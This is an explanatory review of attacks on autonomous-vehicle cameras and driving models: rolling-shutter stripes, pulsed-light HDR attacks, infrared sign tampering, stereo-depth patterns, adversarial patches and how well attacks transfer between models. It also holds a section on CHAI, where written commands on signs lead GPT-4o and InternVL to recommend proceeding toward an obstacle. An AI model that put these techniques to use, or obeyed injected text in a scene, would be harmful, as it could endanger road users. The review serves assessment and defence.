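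When GhostBuster finds stripes, a second network redraws the sign without them. The classifier then read 70.8% of the previously misread signs correctly. Over complete drives, GhostBuster brought the share of misread frames below 20% in 52.9% of trials, including the 5.8% in which it removed every error. Detecting the stripes and redrawing the sign took 24.4 milliseconds on the kind of computer autonomous vehicles use, within the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second.

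GhostBuster is therefore more useful for detecting attacks than for correcting their effects. The recorded drives also included no stripes designed to evade it, so its detection rate against them is unknown.

### Pulsed light and HDR

A camera can achieve high dynamic range (HDR) by combining several exposures of different lengths. The short exposure preserves detail in the sky, for example, and the long one preserves detail in the shadows. In temporal HDR, the camera takes these exposures in sequence, and the ISP fuses them. This works only if the light stays steady during the sequence.

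In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) break that condition with an attack called FLASH. A pulsing lamp pointed at the camera adds more light to some exposures than to others. Longer exposures are more likely to catch a pulse. One HDR sensor cited in the paper uses exposures of 43 and 0.043 milliseconds, a ratio of a thousand to one.

The added light can make the image darker. One common fusion method estimates a point's brightness by dividing each exposure's reading by its exposure time and taking a weighted average of the results. If a pulse adds *E* to one exposure's estimate, the average rises by *E* times that exposure's share of the total weight. Suppose the true brightness is 10, three exposures have equal weight, and a pulse raises the estimate from the long one to 100. The average is then 40. Tone mapping may then darken the image as though the whole scene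 were four times brighter. The pulse may instead saturate the long exposure, so that the ISP discards it and uses only the short exposures, which may be too dark to show much.

An attacker can use FLASH without knowing the fusion method or synchronising exactly with the camera, so it is easier than GhostStripe to try on an unfamiliar camera. Its effect is harder to predict, though, because each image signal processor handles the inconsistent exposures differently.

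Domeke and colleagues tested eight camera platforms. For seven of them, they compared FLASH with a steady light and with randomly timed flashes to separate its effect from ordinary dazzle. The table gives the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under FLASH than under each of these lights.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes | Main response to FLASH |
|---|---|---|---|
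| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Some frames go almost black |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | The whole image goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Brighter than under steady light, with some dark frames compared with random flashes |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than under steady light, slightly darker than under random flashes |
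| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Loses contrast in parts of the image |

These percentages compare FLASH with steady light, which brightens the scene, so an image can be much darker than under steady light without being darker than the original scene. The Wyze camera provides the clearest evidence of real darkening, with a median brightness of 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH. It also switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, its normal response to darkness, in all ten FLASH trials and in none of the twenty comparison trials.

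Even with the camera that lacked HDR, more than a quarter of frames were at least 50% darker under FLASH than under either comparison light, although few were 80% darker or more. Pulsed light can evidently disturb a camera without causing HDR fusion to fail. An assessor who finds that a vehicle doesn't use temporal HDR can discount the fusion failure, but not every effect of a flashing lamp.

### FLASH and the comma 3X

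The eighth platform was the comma 3X, comma's device for running openpilot. The researchers parked the car outdoors and placed the lamp three metres directly in front of the camera, at the same height. They chose this position because earlier tests suggested it would have a strong effect.

The strongest effect was on a traffic cone. In 23 of 100 frames, the cone's area of the image was at least 50% darker than with the lamp off. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8%. But in the median frame, the same area was more than three times as bright as with the lamp off. The camera recorded glare around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian, and a dark horizontal band in the pedestrian trial, but neither target ever went dark.

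openpilot's display changed as well. It showed a green path on the empty road and a red, blocked path with an object present, but under FLASH it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues do not attribute this to a failure in any particular part of openpilot, because they did not observe its internal perception or planning. They also state that the test does not establish a failure of object detection, sensor fusion, planning or vehicle control. Like the lane lines on openpilot's screen, the missing path is weak evidence of how the car would have driven.

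This test also does not establish that HDR caused the damage. The lamp was off in the comparison trials, so they cannot distinguish the effect of FLASH from the dazzle of any bright lamp three metres away. A rolling shutter could also have produced the dark band. Repeating the trial with a steady light and with random flashes, as the researchers did for the other cameras, would help settle this.

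Distance and daylight restrict the attack further. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres, and daytime changes stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings. A car at 50 km/h covers ten metres in 0.7 seconds, so a fixed roadside lamp would have little time to affect it. A slow or waiting car at night is a more plausible target.

Domeke and colleagues tested a defence that compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference before fusion and drops an exposure that differs too much. It rejected the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

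The team ran this test on simulated night scenes in its own image reconstruction software, not in a commercial camera's firmware. Each case had three exposures, and the researchers corrupted only the longest. The unoptimised prototype added about 109 milliseconds to each image, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames per second. The principle looks promising, but an assessor can't count it as protection on any existing vehicle.

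Some newer sensors capture bright and dark detail at the same moment, for instance with two light-sensitive areas in each pixel. Domeke and colleagues don't expect FLASH to transfer directly to these sensors. The label "HDR" on a data sheet is therefore not specific enough, and the assessor needs to know whether the camera takes its exposures in sequence. Radar and lidar would still work under FLASH, but they cannot read a sign or a traffic light.

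### Infrared light on traffic signs

People can't see infrared light, but CMOS sensors can detect some of it. The colour filters over a sensor's pixels let part of it through, and each pixel then records it as red, green or blue. Infrared light on a sign therefore appears in the image as a patch of false colour, usually purple or magenta.

Most commercial cameras have a separate filter that blocks infrared before it reaches the sensor, but some vehicle cameras omit it to see better at night. An attacker can use infrared light to change how a sign looks to a camera without the filter, while a person nearby sees nothing wrong. The attack doesn't work on a camera with an effective filter.

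Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, shone an infrared laser onto signs and recorded them with four infrared-sensitive cameras. They tested two types of sign-recognition system, one that finds and classifies signs in one step and one that does so in two. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time indoors with everything stationary, and at least 80.5% of the time outdoors with a vehicle moving at up to 13 km/h. Because the attacker aims the laser at the sign, they don't have to track the car or match the camera's timing.

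That makes the attack less dependent on one camera's settings than GhostStripe is, but the attackers still chose the position and size of the patch by repeatedly querying a recognition model. A second car without a filter would also record the patch, but its network might still read the sign correctly.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed a spinning display of infrared LEDs in front of signs, tested 12 recognition models, and found that the choice of model made a large difference. In the daytime indoor tests, one model misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance from 5 to 20 metres, while another misread it in 40.7% to 100% of frames, depending on the distance. On a 30 km/h sign, the same two models made errors in only 2% to 17% of frames at five metres, but many more from farther away. A car could therefore misread that sign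 from a distance and read it correctly as it got closer.

All the images in this experiment came from one camera module, with a Sony IMX708 sensor and no filter, so the results for the 12 models cover different networks but not different cameras. The spinning display also works only if the exposure lasts at least one full turn, which rules out bright daylight. GhostStripe needs a short exposure, so one rolling-shutter camera without a filter could be vulnerable to it by day and to the spinning display at night.

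An assessor mainly needs to find out whether the vehicle's cameras have an infrared filter. The sensor's part number doesn't show this, because a camera maker can use the same sensor with or without a filter. Sato and colleagues note that carmakers seldom disclose whether their cameras have one. To the researchers' knowledge, Tesla Model 3 cameras don't, but a carmaker can change cameras between model years. An engineer with access to the camera's images can check by recording an infrared lamp.

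Kühr and colleagues propose adding infrared filters to the cameras. A good filter blocks the infrared light the attack uses, whichever network the car runs. But *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) argues that infrared vision helps cars detect lane markings, and that fitting filters to every camera in a large fleet would be expensive. The paper also reports a test of infrared-absorbing film on the signs themselves, which made the signs considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

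Software can look for the reflections instead. Sato and colleagues built a detector based on the physical characteristics of laser light. In a proof-of-concept test, it detected 96% of attacks and raised false alarms in 6.7% of clean cases. If that rate held on the road, it would raise about 67 false alarms per 1,000 normal signs, too many for a system that brakes or hands control to the driver each time. The group also tested PatchCleanser, a defence meant to guarantee a correct reading when an attacker alters a small part of an image. PatchCleanser gave a wrong guarantee in at least 33.5% of cases.

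### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. It finds the same point in both and measures how far the point has shifted between them, a quantity called disparity. Distance equals the focal length (in pixels) times the gap between the two lenses, divided by the disparity, so nearer objects shift more.

The software finds the shift by comparing a small area of the left image with candidate areas in the right image and choosing the closest match. On a striped surface, several candidates look almost the same. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this using a matching cost *C*(*x*, *d*) for pixel *x* and disparity *d*. If the pattern repeats every *s* pixels, then *C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *ns*) for every whole number *n*.

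Suppose a stereo camera's focal length in pixels times the gap between its lenses in metres is 80. A car 10 metres away then has a disparity of 8 pixels. If a pattern on the car repeats every 4 pixels, disparities of 4 and 12 pixels match about as well, so the system could place the car at 20 metres or 6.7 metres instead.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control errors in stereo depth estimates. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. They also tested the Intel RealSense D435, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks that estimate depth, and a model that combines stereo with lidar.

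The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports the same basic weakness across the sensors, algorithms and models tested. The evidence is broader than for any of the other camera attacks because the weakness comes from the matching problem itself. Ordinary objects such as fences can also trigger it, so carmakers have reason to fix it even without an attacker.

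But stripes don't always work. In an experiment in *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simply repeated pattern barely changed the result, and the system estimated 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. Repetition makes several matches look similar, but something else has to make the system choose a wrong one. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration. Both differ between cameras, so the size of the error on another model may differ from that on the ZED2.

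In the study's real driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A widely used autonomous driving framework judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, and half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. These results are good reason to test other vehicles that brake based on stereo depth, but a vehicle that requires radar to confirm an obstacle might respond differently.

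*DoubleStar*, an earlier attack on ZED and Intel RealSense cameras, also exploits stereo matching, but it does so by projecting light from two sources to create a false obstacle. A defence that looks only for repeating patterns may therefore miss it.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and developed their own, which uses the similarity scores between candidate matches. For the standard algorithms, the software detects when a repeated pattern has produced several good matches and avoids choosing a wrong one. For the neural networks, the team changed the models. The team tested the approach in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at the university's test site. The defence belongs in the depth software, so one vehicle could have it while another with the same stereo camera does not.

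### Comparing the attacks

The table lists the vehicle property an assessor should check for each attack. If a vehicle lacks that property, the assessor can usually rule out the attack. Otherwise, the attack needs to be tested with the vehicle's own camera and network.

| Attack | Required camera property | Cameras tested | What would stop it carrying over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostStripe | Rolling shutter, short exposures, and a lens that makes the sign cover enough rows | Leopard LI-USB30-AR023ZWDR on the road and in the laboratory; Arducam AR1820HS in the laboratory | A global shutter; long exposures; different timing or lens, unless the attacker retunes the light. GhostBuster helps only partly |
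| FLASH | HDR that takes its exposures in sequence | The seven cameras in the earlier table, one of them without HDR, and the comma 3X | Daylight or distance; probably HDR that captures all detail at once; exposure rejection, if a maker builds it into the camera |
| Infrared laser on signs | No infrared filter | Four infrared-sensitive cameras | An effective infrared filter, or a network that still reads the sign correctly |
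| Spinning infrared display | No infrared filter, and exposures at least as long as one turn of the display | One module with a Sony IMX708 sensor | An effective infrared filter; the short exposures of bright daylight; a network that still reads the sign correctly |
| Stereo depth illusion | Distance estimates from matching two images | ZED2 and Intel RealSense D435 | No use of stereo depth; matching software that handles repeated patterns; possibly a separate distance sensor that must confirm the obstacle |

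## Judging whether an attack on one model works on another

A data sheet is often enough to rule out a camera attack, but it rarely shows whether an attack on one neural network will work on another. Networks with different weights may still fail in the same way, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

Published results seem to conflict. One study of driving models found almost no transfer of attacks between different model families, while another reported transfer rates of 73% to 91%. Part of the gap comes from how each study counted success, so an assessor needs to understand the measures before relying on either result.

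### The gradient argument

An attacker who can inspect a network uses its loss, a number that rises as the network's output gets worse. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Together, these values show how to raise the loss the most with a small change to the image.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analysed when a change designed on a surrogate model also harms the target. They treated the loss as a straight line over small changes. Let *s* be the surrogate's gradient and *t* the target's, with lengths |*s*| and |*t*|. An attacker who may change the image by a total amount ε moves it in the surrogate's worst direction, so the change is ε*s*/|*s*|. The target's loss then rises by about

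ε × |*t*| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target would follow *t* itself and raise the loss by ε × |*t*|. The transferred attack therefore achieves a fraction cos θ of what a white-box attack would. If the gradients point the same way, it loses nothing. If they are at right angles, it does nothing, and if cos θ is negative, it makes the target's output slightly better.

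Even a small cosine can matter. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels contains about 519,000 numbers, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0014. A cosine of 0.1 between two networks would be about 70 times that.

The length |*t*| depends only on the target. A network with large gradients is fragile, so many different attacks will work on it. A high success rate against one vehicle may therefore mean that its network is fragile, not that it resembles the surrogate.

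Demontis and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better when the surrogate's loss is smooth. On a bumpy loss, the attacker can get stuck on a peak that exists only in that surrogate, so simpler models often make better surrogates. They confirmed the analysis on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware.

*S4ST* (2024) found that a measure of alignment between models reliably predicted how well attacks transferred, but computing it requires access to the target's internals, which an assessor usually lacks. The straight-line argument also covers only small changes, whereas most attacks take many steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that the gradients of the surrogate and target models may point further and further apart after the first few steps. Extra steps can therefore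 make an attack stronger on the surrogate but not on the target.

Later theory has not removed this limit. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves its method has an advantage on an unseen target, but only for a single step and under certain assumptions about the two models' gradients.

How well a surrogate resists attack also doesn't reliably predict whether attacks designed on it will transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 image classifiers hardened against attack by their robustness, then tested whether attacks designed on the more robust ones transferred better. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, with no consistent direction. An assessor therefore shouldn't dismiss an attack because its designers used an easily fooled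 surrogate.

### Why the gradients of two networks might align

One explanation for why attacks transfer between networks is that the networks learn the same fragile features. A network uses whatever helps it predict the right label in its training images. Some of these features are sturdy, such as the octagonal outline of a stop sign. Others are faint textures that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small change. Two networks trained on similar road scenes may learn the same faint textures, so a change that reverses one of these textures would mislead both networks. This would explain transfer between networks with no parts in common, and it suggests that shared training data should make transfer more likely.

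An attack may transfer poorly even between models trained on the same data. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) used CILRS, a network that steers and accelerates a simulated car, to design a barely visible pattern, then tested the pattern on the closely related CILR. Both networks have ResNet backbones and learned from the same ten hours of driving. The pattern changed CILRS's steering by 29.2° on average, but the paper describes its transfer to CILR as weak and shows the results only as a graph. Two rival attacks also transferred weakly. This evidence covers one pair of networks and dates from 2024, when the paper appeared in a journal.

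A shared backbone is a more direct reason for alignment. By the chain rule, a network's gradient is the product of two parts: how each feature responds to each pixel, and how the loss depends on each feature. If two networks have the same backbone weights and receive the same image, the first part is identical. Their gradients can still differ, because the later layers may rely on different features. But an attacker can try to change the features so much that any later layers will fail.

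*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tests that idea on 352 image classifiers built from 21 families of public backbone. The attack uses only the backbone, and changes an image step by step to move the image's features as far as possible from the original ones. It beat a black-box attack that queried the target many times, and was often nearly as effective as white-box attacks.

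Those results, from about 20,000 comparisons, are a good reason to worry about public backbones. However, every comparison was between classifiers with the same backbone, so the study doesn't measure how much less an attack would transfer to a classifier with a different backbone. The study also tested networks that classify single images, not driving systems.

Preprocessing can help or hinder transfer before the image reaches the backbone. Suppose an attack brightens every other column of pixels and darkens the columns between them. A system that halves the image's width by averaging neighbouring columns will cancel the pattern, while one that keeps the full width will pass it to the network. Two vehicles with the same network but different image sizes may therefore respond differently to the same fine pattern, while a coarse pattern would reach the network in both.

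*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports much stronger transfer than Zhang and colleagues did. Its researchers designed patches on one version of a driving model and tried them on two others with the same ResNet-34 backbone but different later layers. The patches scored 100% on one of the paper's two success measures. On the other, they did about as well as when the attacker knew the weights.

Both studies involved related driving models with ResNet backbones, so the type of backbone doesn't explain why attacks transferred weakly in one study and strongly in the other. One possible reason is that a patch can change its pixels far more than a barely visible pattern can. How closely the backbones' weights match may also matter.

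### DERAIL and the meaning of "100%"

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents DERAIL, an attack on planners that choose a path from a fixed set. Such a planner extracts features from the camera images, scores each candidate path and selects the highest-scoring one. DERAIL changes the images so that an unsafe path scores highest. The researchers used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, which rates each chosen path from 0 to 1 for collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

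To test transfer, the team designed one faint pattern using each planner, added it to the camera images, and ran the other planners on the altered images. Three of the four planners, GTRS-DP, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, come from one family and share a VoVNet-99 backbone, an overhead-view module, and the same cropping and resizing. The fourth, DiffusionDrive, has a ResNet-34 backbone and uses images half as wide and half as high.

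The paper reports near-zero transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners but gives no numbers for it, because its transfer table covers only the GTRS family. Within that family, the paper reports partial transfer, although the table lists a success rate of 100%.

The 100% success rate is misleading because Bouzidi and colleagues count any fall in the score as a success. On GTRS-Aug, a transferred attack succeeded 100% of the time but lowered the score by only 0.03. In a separate test on one recorded drive, even a patch of random texture succeeded 100% of the time on GTRS-Aug, although it reduced the score by only 0.01%. Across all the drives, random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time with almost no effect on the average score. That is roughly the rate one would expect if a meaningless change is about as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

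The size of the fall is more informative, but it needs something to compare it with. The usual transfer rate is

success on the target ÷ success on the source.

One measure is how much of its strength an attack keeps when it is used on another model. Another is the damage from the transferred attack divided by the damage from a white-box attack on the same target. This ratio shows how close an attacker who doesn't know the target's internals comes to doing as much damage as one who does. The table applies both measures to DERAIL.

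| Measure | Designed on GTRS-DP, tried on GTRS-Dense | Designed on GTRS-Dense, tried on GTRS-DP |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate as the paper counts it | 100% | 100% |
| Fall in the target's score | 0.086 | 0.067 |
| Fall in the source's score | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Fall in the target's score under a white-box attack | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Target's fall ÷ source's fall | 11% | 23% |
| Transferred fall ÷ white-box fall on the same target | 30% | 9% |

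The two ratios rank the attacks in opposite order. GTRS-DP is so fragile that its own attack cuts its score by 0.78. Dividing by that number makes the attack's effect on GTRS-Dense look small, even though it is the larger of the two transferred drops in score. Dividing by the source model's drop therefore hides how much damage was possible on the target model.

Comparing the fall with white-box damage can mislead in a different way. GTRS-Dense is more robust, so a modest fall of 0.086 counts as 30% of the white-box damage. For a very robust target, a fall too small to matter on the road could still be a high percentage. An assessor should ask for the fall itself as well as both ratios.

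These numbers don't distinguish between kinds of failure. GTRS-DP collided in 11.39% of scenes under the transferred attack but in 7.59% under the white-box attack, even though the white-box attack cut its score to 0.09. A path that leaves the road also scores zero, so the white-box attack may have sent many paths off the road instead. The difference in collisions is also small. All the collision rates in the table match whole numbers out of 79 scenes, which would mean nine collisions under the transferred attack, six under the white-box attack and four with no attack.

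Bouzidi and colleagues credit the partial transfer to the shared backbone, overhead-view module and preprocessing. That is plausible, but the score of GTRS-Aug, a model from the same family, fell by only about 0.03, which is 9% of its fall under the white-box attack. They attribute this to training on deliberately altered images. The transfer table also has no random pattern of equal strength for comparison, so a fall as small as 0.03 may not be due to the attack's design.

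Access to the backbone was less useful here than in the tests by Arakelyan and colleagues. Bouzidi's team also ran an attack that only scrambled the features from the planner's image encoder. It cut the GTRS scores by 19% to 23%, compared with 40% to 80% for DERAIL, and did not lower DiffusionDrive's average score. A planner can still choose a safe path from damaged features, so an attacker may know how to corrupt the features of two planners that share a backbone without knowing how to make either one crash.

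### Vision-language models and the 73% to 91% result

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA driving simulator to test attacks on Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three models that take images of the road and recommend an action in words. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend driving on while a pedestrian crossed. In the other, a patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right, into a barrier.

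The group designed a patch for each model by querying that model repeatedly, then tested the patch on the other two. At the crossing, patches succeeded 71.7% to 84.4% of the time on the model they were designed for and 58.3% to 72.1% of the time on the others. From these results, the group calculated transfer rates of 73% to 91% at the crossing and slightly higher rates on the motorway.

One of the published transfer rates for the crossing is wrong by the paper's own formula. The LeapVAD patch succeeded 71.7% of the time on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive, so its transfer rate is 72.1 ÷ 71.7, or 1.01. The paper gives 0.85, which is 72.1 divided by 84.4, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch. The motorway table has the same error, giving 0.87 instead of 1.01.

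The correction changes which model looks most vulnerable. The paper scores each model's vulnerability as the average transfer rate of the two patches designed for other models. The table shows this score recalculated for the crossing, along with two other measures.

| Target | Average success of the other models' patches | Published vulnerability score | Corrected score | Other patches' success ÷ success of the target's own patch |
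|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 63.5% | 0.820 | 0.820 | 83% |
| OmniDrive | 65.2% | 0.810 | 0.886 | 77% |
| LeapVAD | 65.3% | 0.814 | 0.814 | 91% |

Dolphins is the most vulnerable model by the published score, OmniDrive by the corrected score, and LeapVAD by the last column. The success rates of the other models' patches barely differ, so the rankings mostly reflect the choice of divisor. An assessor shouldn't use them to choose a safer model.

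Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that attacks transfer mainly because models share vision encoders. An encoder turns the image into features, as a backbone does. They group Dolphins and LeapVAD together because their encoders are based on CLIP, a widely used network trained on images and captions, and treat OmniDrive as partly isolated. But the paper describes each model as having a different encoder, and the published vulnerability scores of 0.82 and 0.81 are too close to support a difference.

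The corrected rates give the opposite ordering. Averaged over both directions, transfer at the crossing was 0.86 between Dolphins and LeapVAD and 0.91 between OmniDrive and LeapVAD. Transfer on the motorway was also higher between OmniDrive and LeapVAD. Neither ordering can establish what the encoder contributes, because there are only three models and they also differ in their language models and in how they combine vision with language.

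A bigger problem is that the transfer rates don't subtract the mistakes the models make without a patch. Suppose both models give the unsafe recommendation 40% of the time without a patch, and an attack raises that to 75% on the source and 60% on the target. The transfer rate is 60 ÷ 75, or 80%. If we count only the mistakes the patch added, it is 20 ÷ 35, or 57%. The researchers ran trials without a patch, but their protocol includes no trials with an ordinary advertisement in the same place, so part of the effect could come from any bright, unusual picture beside the road.

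The study still gives good reason to test a patch designed for one vision-language model on others. The patches worked on all three targets in two quite different scenes, and in most frames. But each result comes from five simulated drives with about 8 to 12 frames each, and it measures the model's recommendations rather than a complete vehicle's behavior.

### Why the two studies can both be right

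DERAIL's transfer test used a faint pattern that changed the camera feed directly, while Fernandez and colleagues used a visible patch in the scene. Resizing can destroy a faint pattern but is less likely to destroy a large patch, and DiffusionDrive resizes its images differently from the GTRS planners. The studies also attacked different kinds of model, one that scores paths and one that answers in words.

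Every pair in the table above would have scored 100% if Bouzidi and colleagues had used the standard transfer rate with their own definition of success. That is higher than any result Fernandez and colleagues published. Measured by the fall in score, the same attacks kept 9% to 30% of the white-box damage. The low figures from Bouzidi and colleagues are therefore not on the same scale as the high figures from Fernandez and colleagues.

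The more relevant study for an assessor is the one whose attack and model more closely resemble the case being judged. If someone reports a printed patch that fools a vision-language model, DERAIL's near-zero result gives little reason to expect the patch to fail on another model. The 73% to 91% range is likewise a poor guide for an invisible change to the camera feed of a path-scoring planner. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that attacks on driving agents lose strength when the surrogate and the target have learned different driving policies, so the assessor should also compare how the two systems drive.

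### Designing one patch on several detectors

An attacker who doesn't know the target can design a patch on several surrogates at once, which is called ensemble training. The attacker adds up the losses from all the surrogates and changes the patch to reduce the total, so a change that works on only one of them reduces it only a little.

The gradient argument explains why using several surrogates helps. Suppose that 20% of each network's gradient, measured by squared length, is shared by all networks and the rest is unique to each. The gradient of a single surrogate then has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the gradient of a new target. Averaging the gradients of two surrogates raises this to 0.26, and averaging ten raises it to 0.38, because the unique parts partly cancel. The similarity cannot exceed 0.45 with any number of surrogates. Real gradients don't divide this neatly, but the example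 shows why the first few surrogates help most.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used ensemble training in an attack called AdvAD. They designed a patch on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and adjusted each detector's share of the total loss during training. They also varied the lighting and angle and blanked out random parts of the patch so it wouldn't depend on any one area. They did not use a third detector, SSD, to design the patch.

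The researchers measured detection accuracy by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. On the public COCO photo collection, SSD scored 56.9 when a plain grey patch covered part of each object and 32.1 with the AdvAD patch. The grey patch is the baseline because any patch hides part of the object. An older patch designed on a single surrogate, a YOLOv5 model, lowered SSD's score to 37.5, a drop more than three quarters as large as AdvAD's.

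The paper also includes tests with other combinations of surrogates, so each detector can be left out in turn. The last column shows how much of the loss in accuracy remained when the attacker had no access to the target.

| Target | Accuracy with a grey patch | With a patch designed without the target | With the strongest patch designed on the target and others | Share of the damage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
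| YOLOv5 | 58.9 | 28.2 | 22.9 | 85% |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.0 | 33.9 | 28.3 | 70% |
| SSD | 56.9 | 32.1 | 21.0 | 69% |

These figures are high, given that Faster R-CNN works in two steps and the other two detectors in one. The choice of surrogates can matter more than whether the target is among them. In one case, a patch designed on Faster R-CNN and SSD reduced YOLOv5's score to 28.2, while one designed on YOLOv5 and SSD reduced it only to 33.1.

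Removing the adjustable shares changed accuracy under attack by less than half a point on each detector. An attacker could therefore get most of the benefit by using two suitable detectors without the paper's more elaborate method.

The real-world evidence is much thinner. Zhu and colleagues printed the patches and photographed them indoors and outdoors, on vehicles and near people. They also placed the patches on trucks in the CARLA simulator. The paper shows pictures in which detectors miss or misplace objects and describes the attack as highly successful, but it gives no success rates for the printed patches or the simulator. Its numbers establish transfer between detectors only in digital images.

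### Misleading signs that a model can read

Vision-language models can read text in the scene and may treat it as an instruction. This weakness doesn't depend on gradients. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put short written commands on signs and optimised the wording and colours for each target model. The attack needed only the model's answers.

The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is closed, and InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public. Both are well behind current models. In the driving test, each model had to choose an action based on a set of camera images. On images that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 82% of the time with a sign and 2% without one. InternVL gave it 51% of the time with a sign and 33% without one. The signs therefore raised the rate by 80 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 18 for InternVL.

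The team also printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic car that faced an obstacle. With the sign on the obstacle, GPT-4o output an instruction to proceed in 88% of cases, compared with 4% without a sign. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54%. GPT-4o's responses sometimes mentioned a possible collision but still followed the sign.

Burbano and colleagues call their test on new images "transferability", but it doesn't measure transfer between models. They designed separate signs for GPT-4o and InternVL and did not report results for either model on the sign designed for the other. Their results show that the same kind of attack works on both models, but not whether the same sign would.

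There is some reason to expect the signs to work on other models. In the driving test, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked 66% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 84% for the fully optimised sign. The figures for InternVL were 51% and 55%. Much of the effect came from the meaning of the words, which could affect any model that reads the language. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading. If they are right, two models could share this weakness because both read well, even if an inventory of their parts finds none in common.

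### Whether different models protect each other

The evidence is mixed on whether a carmaker can protect itself by using a different model from its competitors, or by running several models in one car and comparing their answers. Bouzidi and colleagues describe the variety among planners as a real, though unintended, barrier, which seems reasonable for faint patterns. But the detector results show that an attacker can weaken that barrier by using several models to design a patch.

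Fernandez and colleagues tested the second approach by combining the predictions of their three models. This reduced the attack's success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time.

Taking a majority vote makes matters worse when each model is wrong more than half the time. If three models each give the unsafe answer 65% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will give it 72% of the time. If each is wrong only 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. Voting would help less if the models failed on the same frames.

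The decision rule therefore matters as much as the number of models. A car that drove on only when all three models agreed it could would make the mistake 27% of the time in the 65% example, again assuming independent failures. It would also brake unnecessarily whenever one model raised a false alarm. An assessor of a vehicle that uses several models should ask how it resolves disagreements and whether anyone has tested it with an attack designed against all of them.

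### Isolating the effect of a shared part

None of these studies measures how much a shared backbone contributes to transfer between driving systems. Comparing the GTRS planners with DiffusionDrive doesn't isolate the backbone's effect, because the GTRS planners share several parts and DiffusionDrive differs from them in several ways. Arakelyan and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment, but they had no targets with a different backbone.

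The missing experiment would start with one source model and one attack. Researchers would then build a reference target with the source's backbone weights, preprocessing and training data, but with later layers trained from a new random initialization. Each further target would differ from the reference in only one aspect of its design or training.

| Change from the reference target | What the comparison measures |
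|---|---|
| Train the backbone further on the driving task | Whether fine-tuning weakens the link |
| Use the same backbone structure with separately trained weights | The effect of shared weights |
| Replace that separately trained backbone with one of a different structure, trained on the same data | The effect of shared structure |
| Change only the image size or cropping, then retrain the later layers | The effect of shared preprocessing |
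| Train the later layers on different road images | The effect of shared driving data |

Suppose the attack lowers the score by 0.20 on the reference target, by 0.07 when the target's weights are trained separately, and by 0.06 when its backbone has a different structure. Most of the transfer would then come from the shared weights, and almost none from the shared structure. If the score fell by 0.20 in all three cases, the backbone would not be the cause, and the researchers would check the preprocessing or the data.

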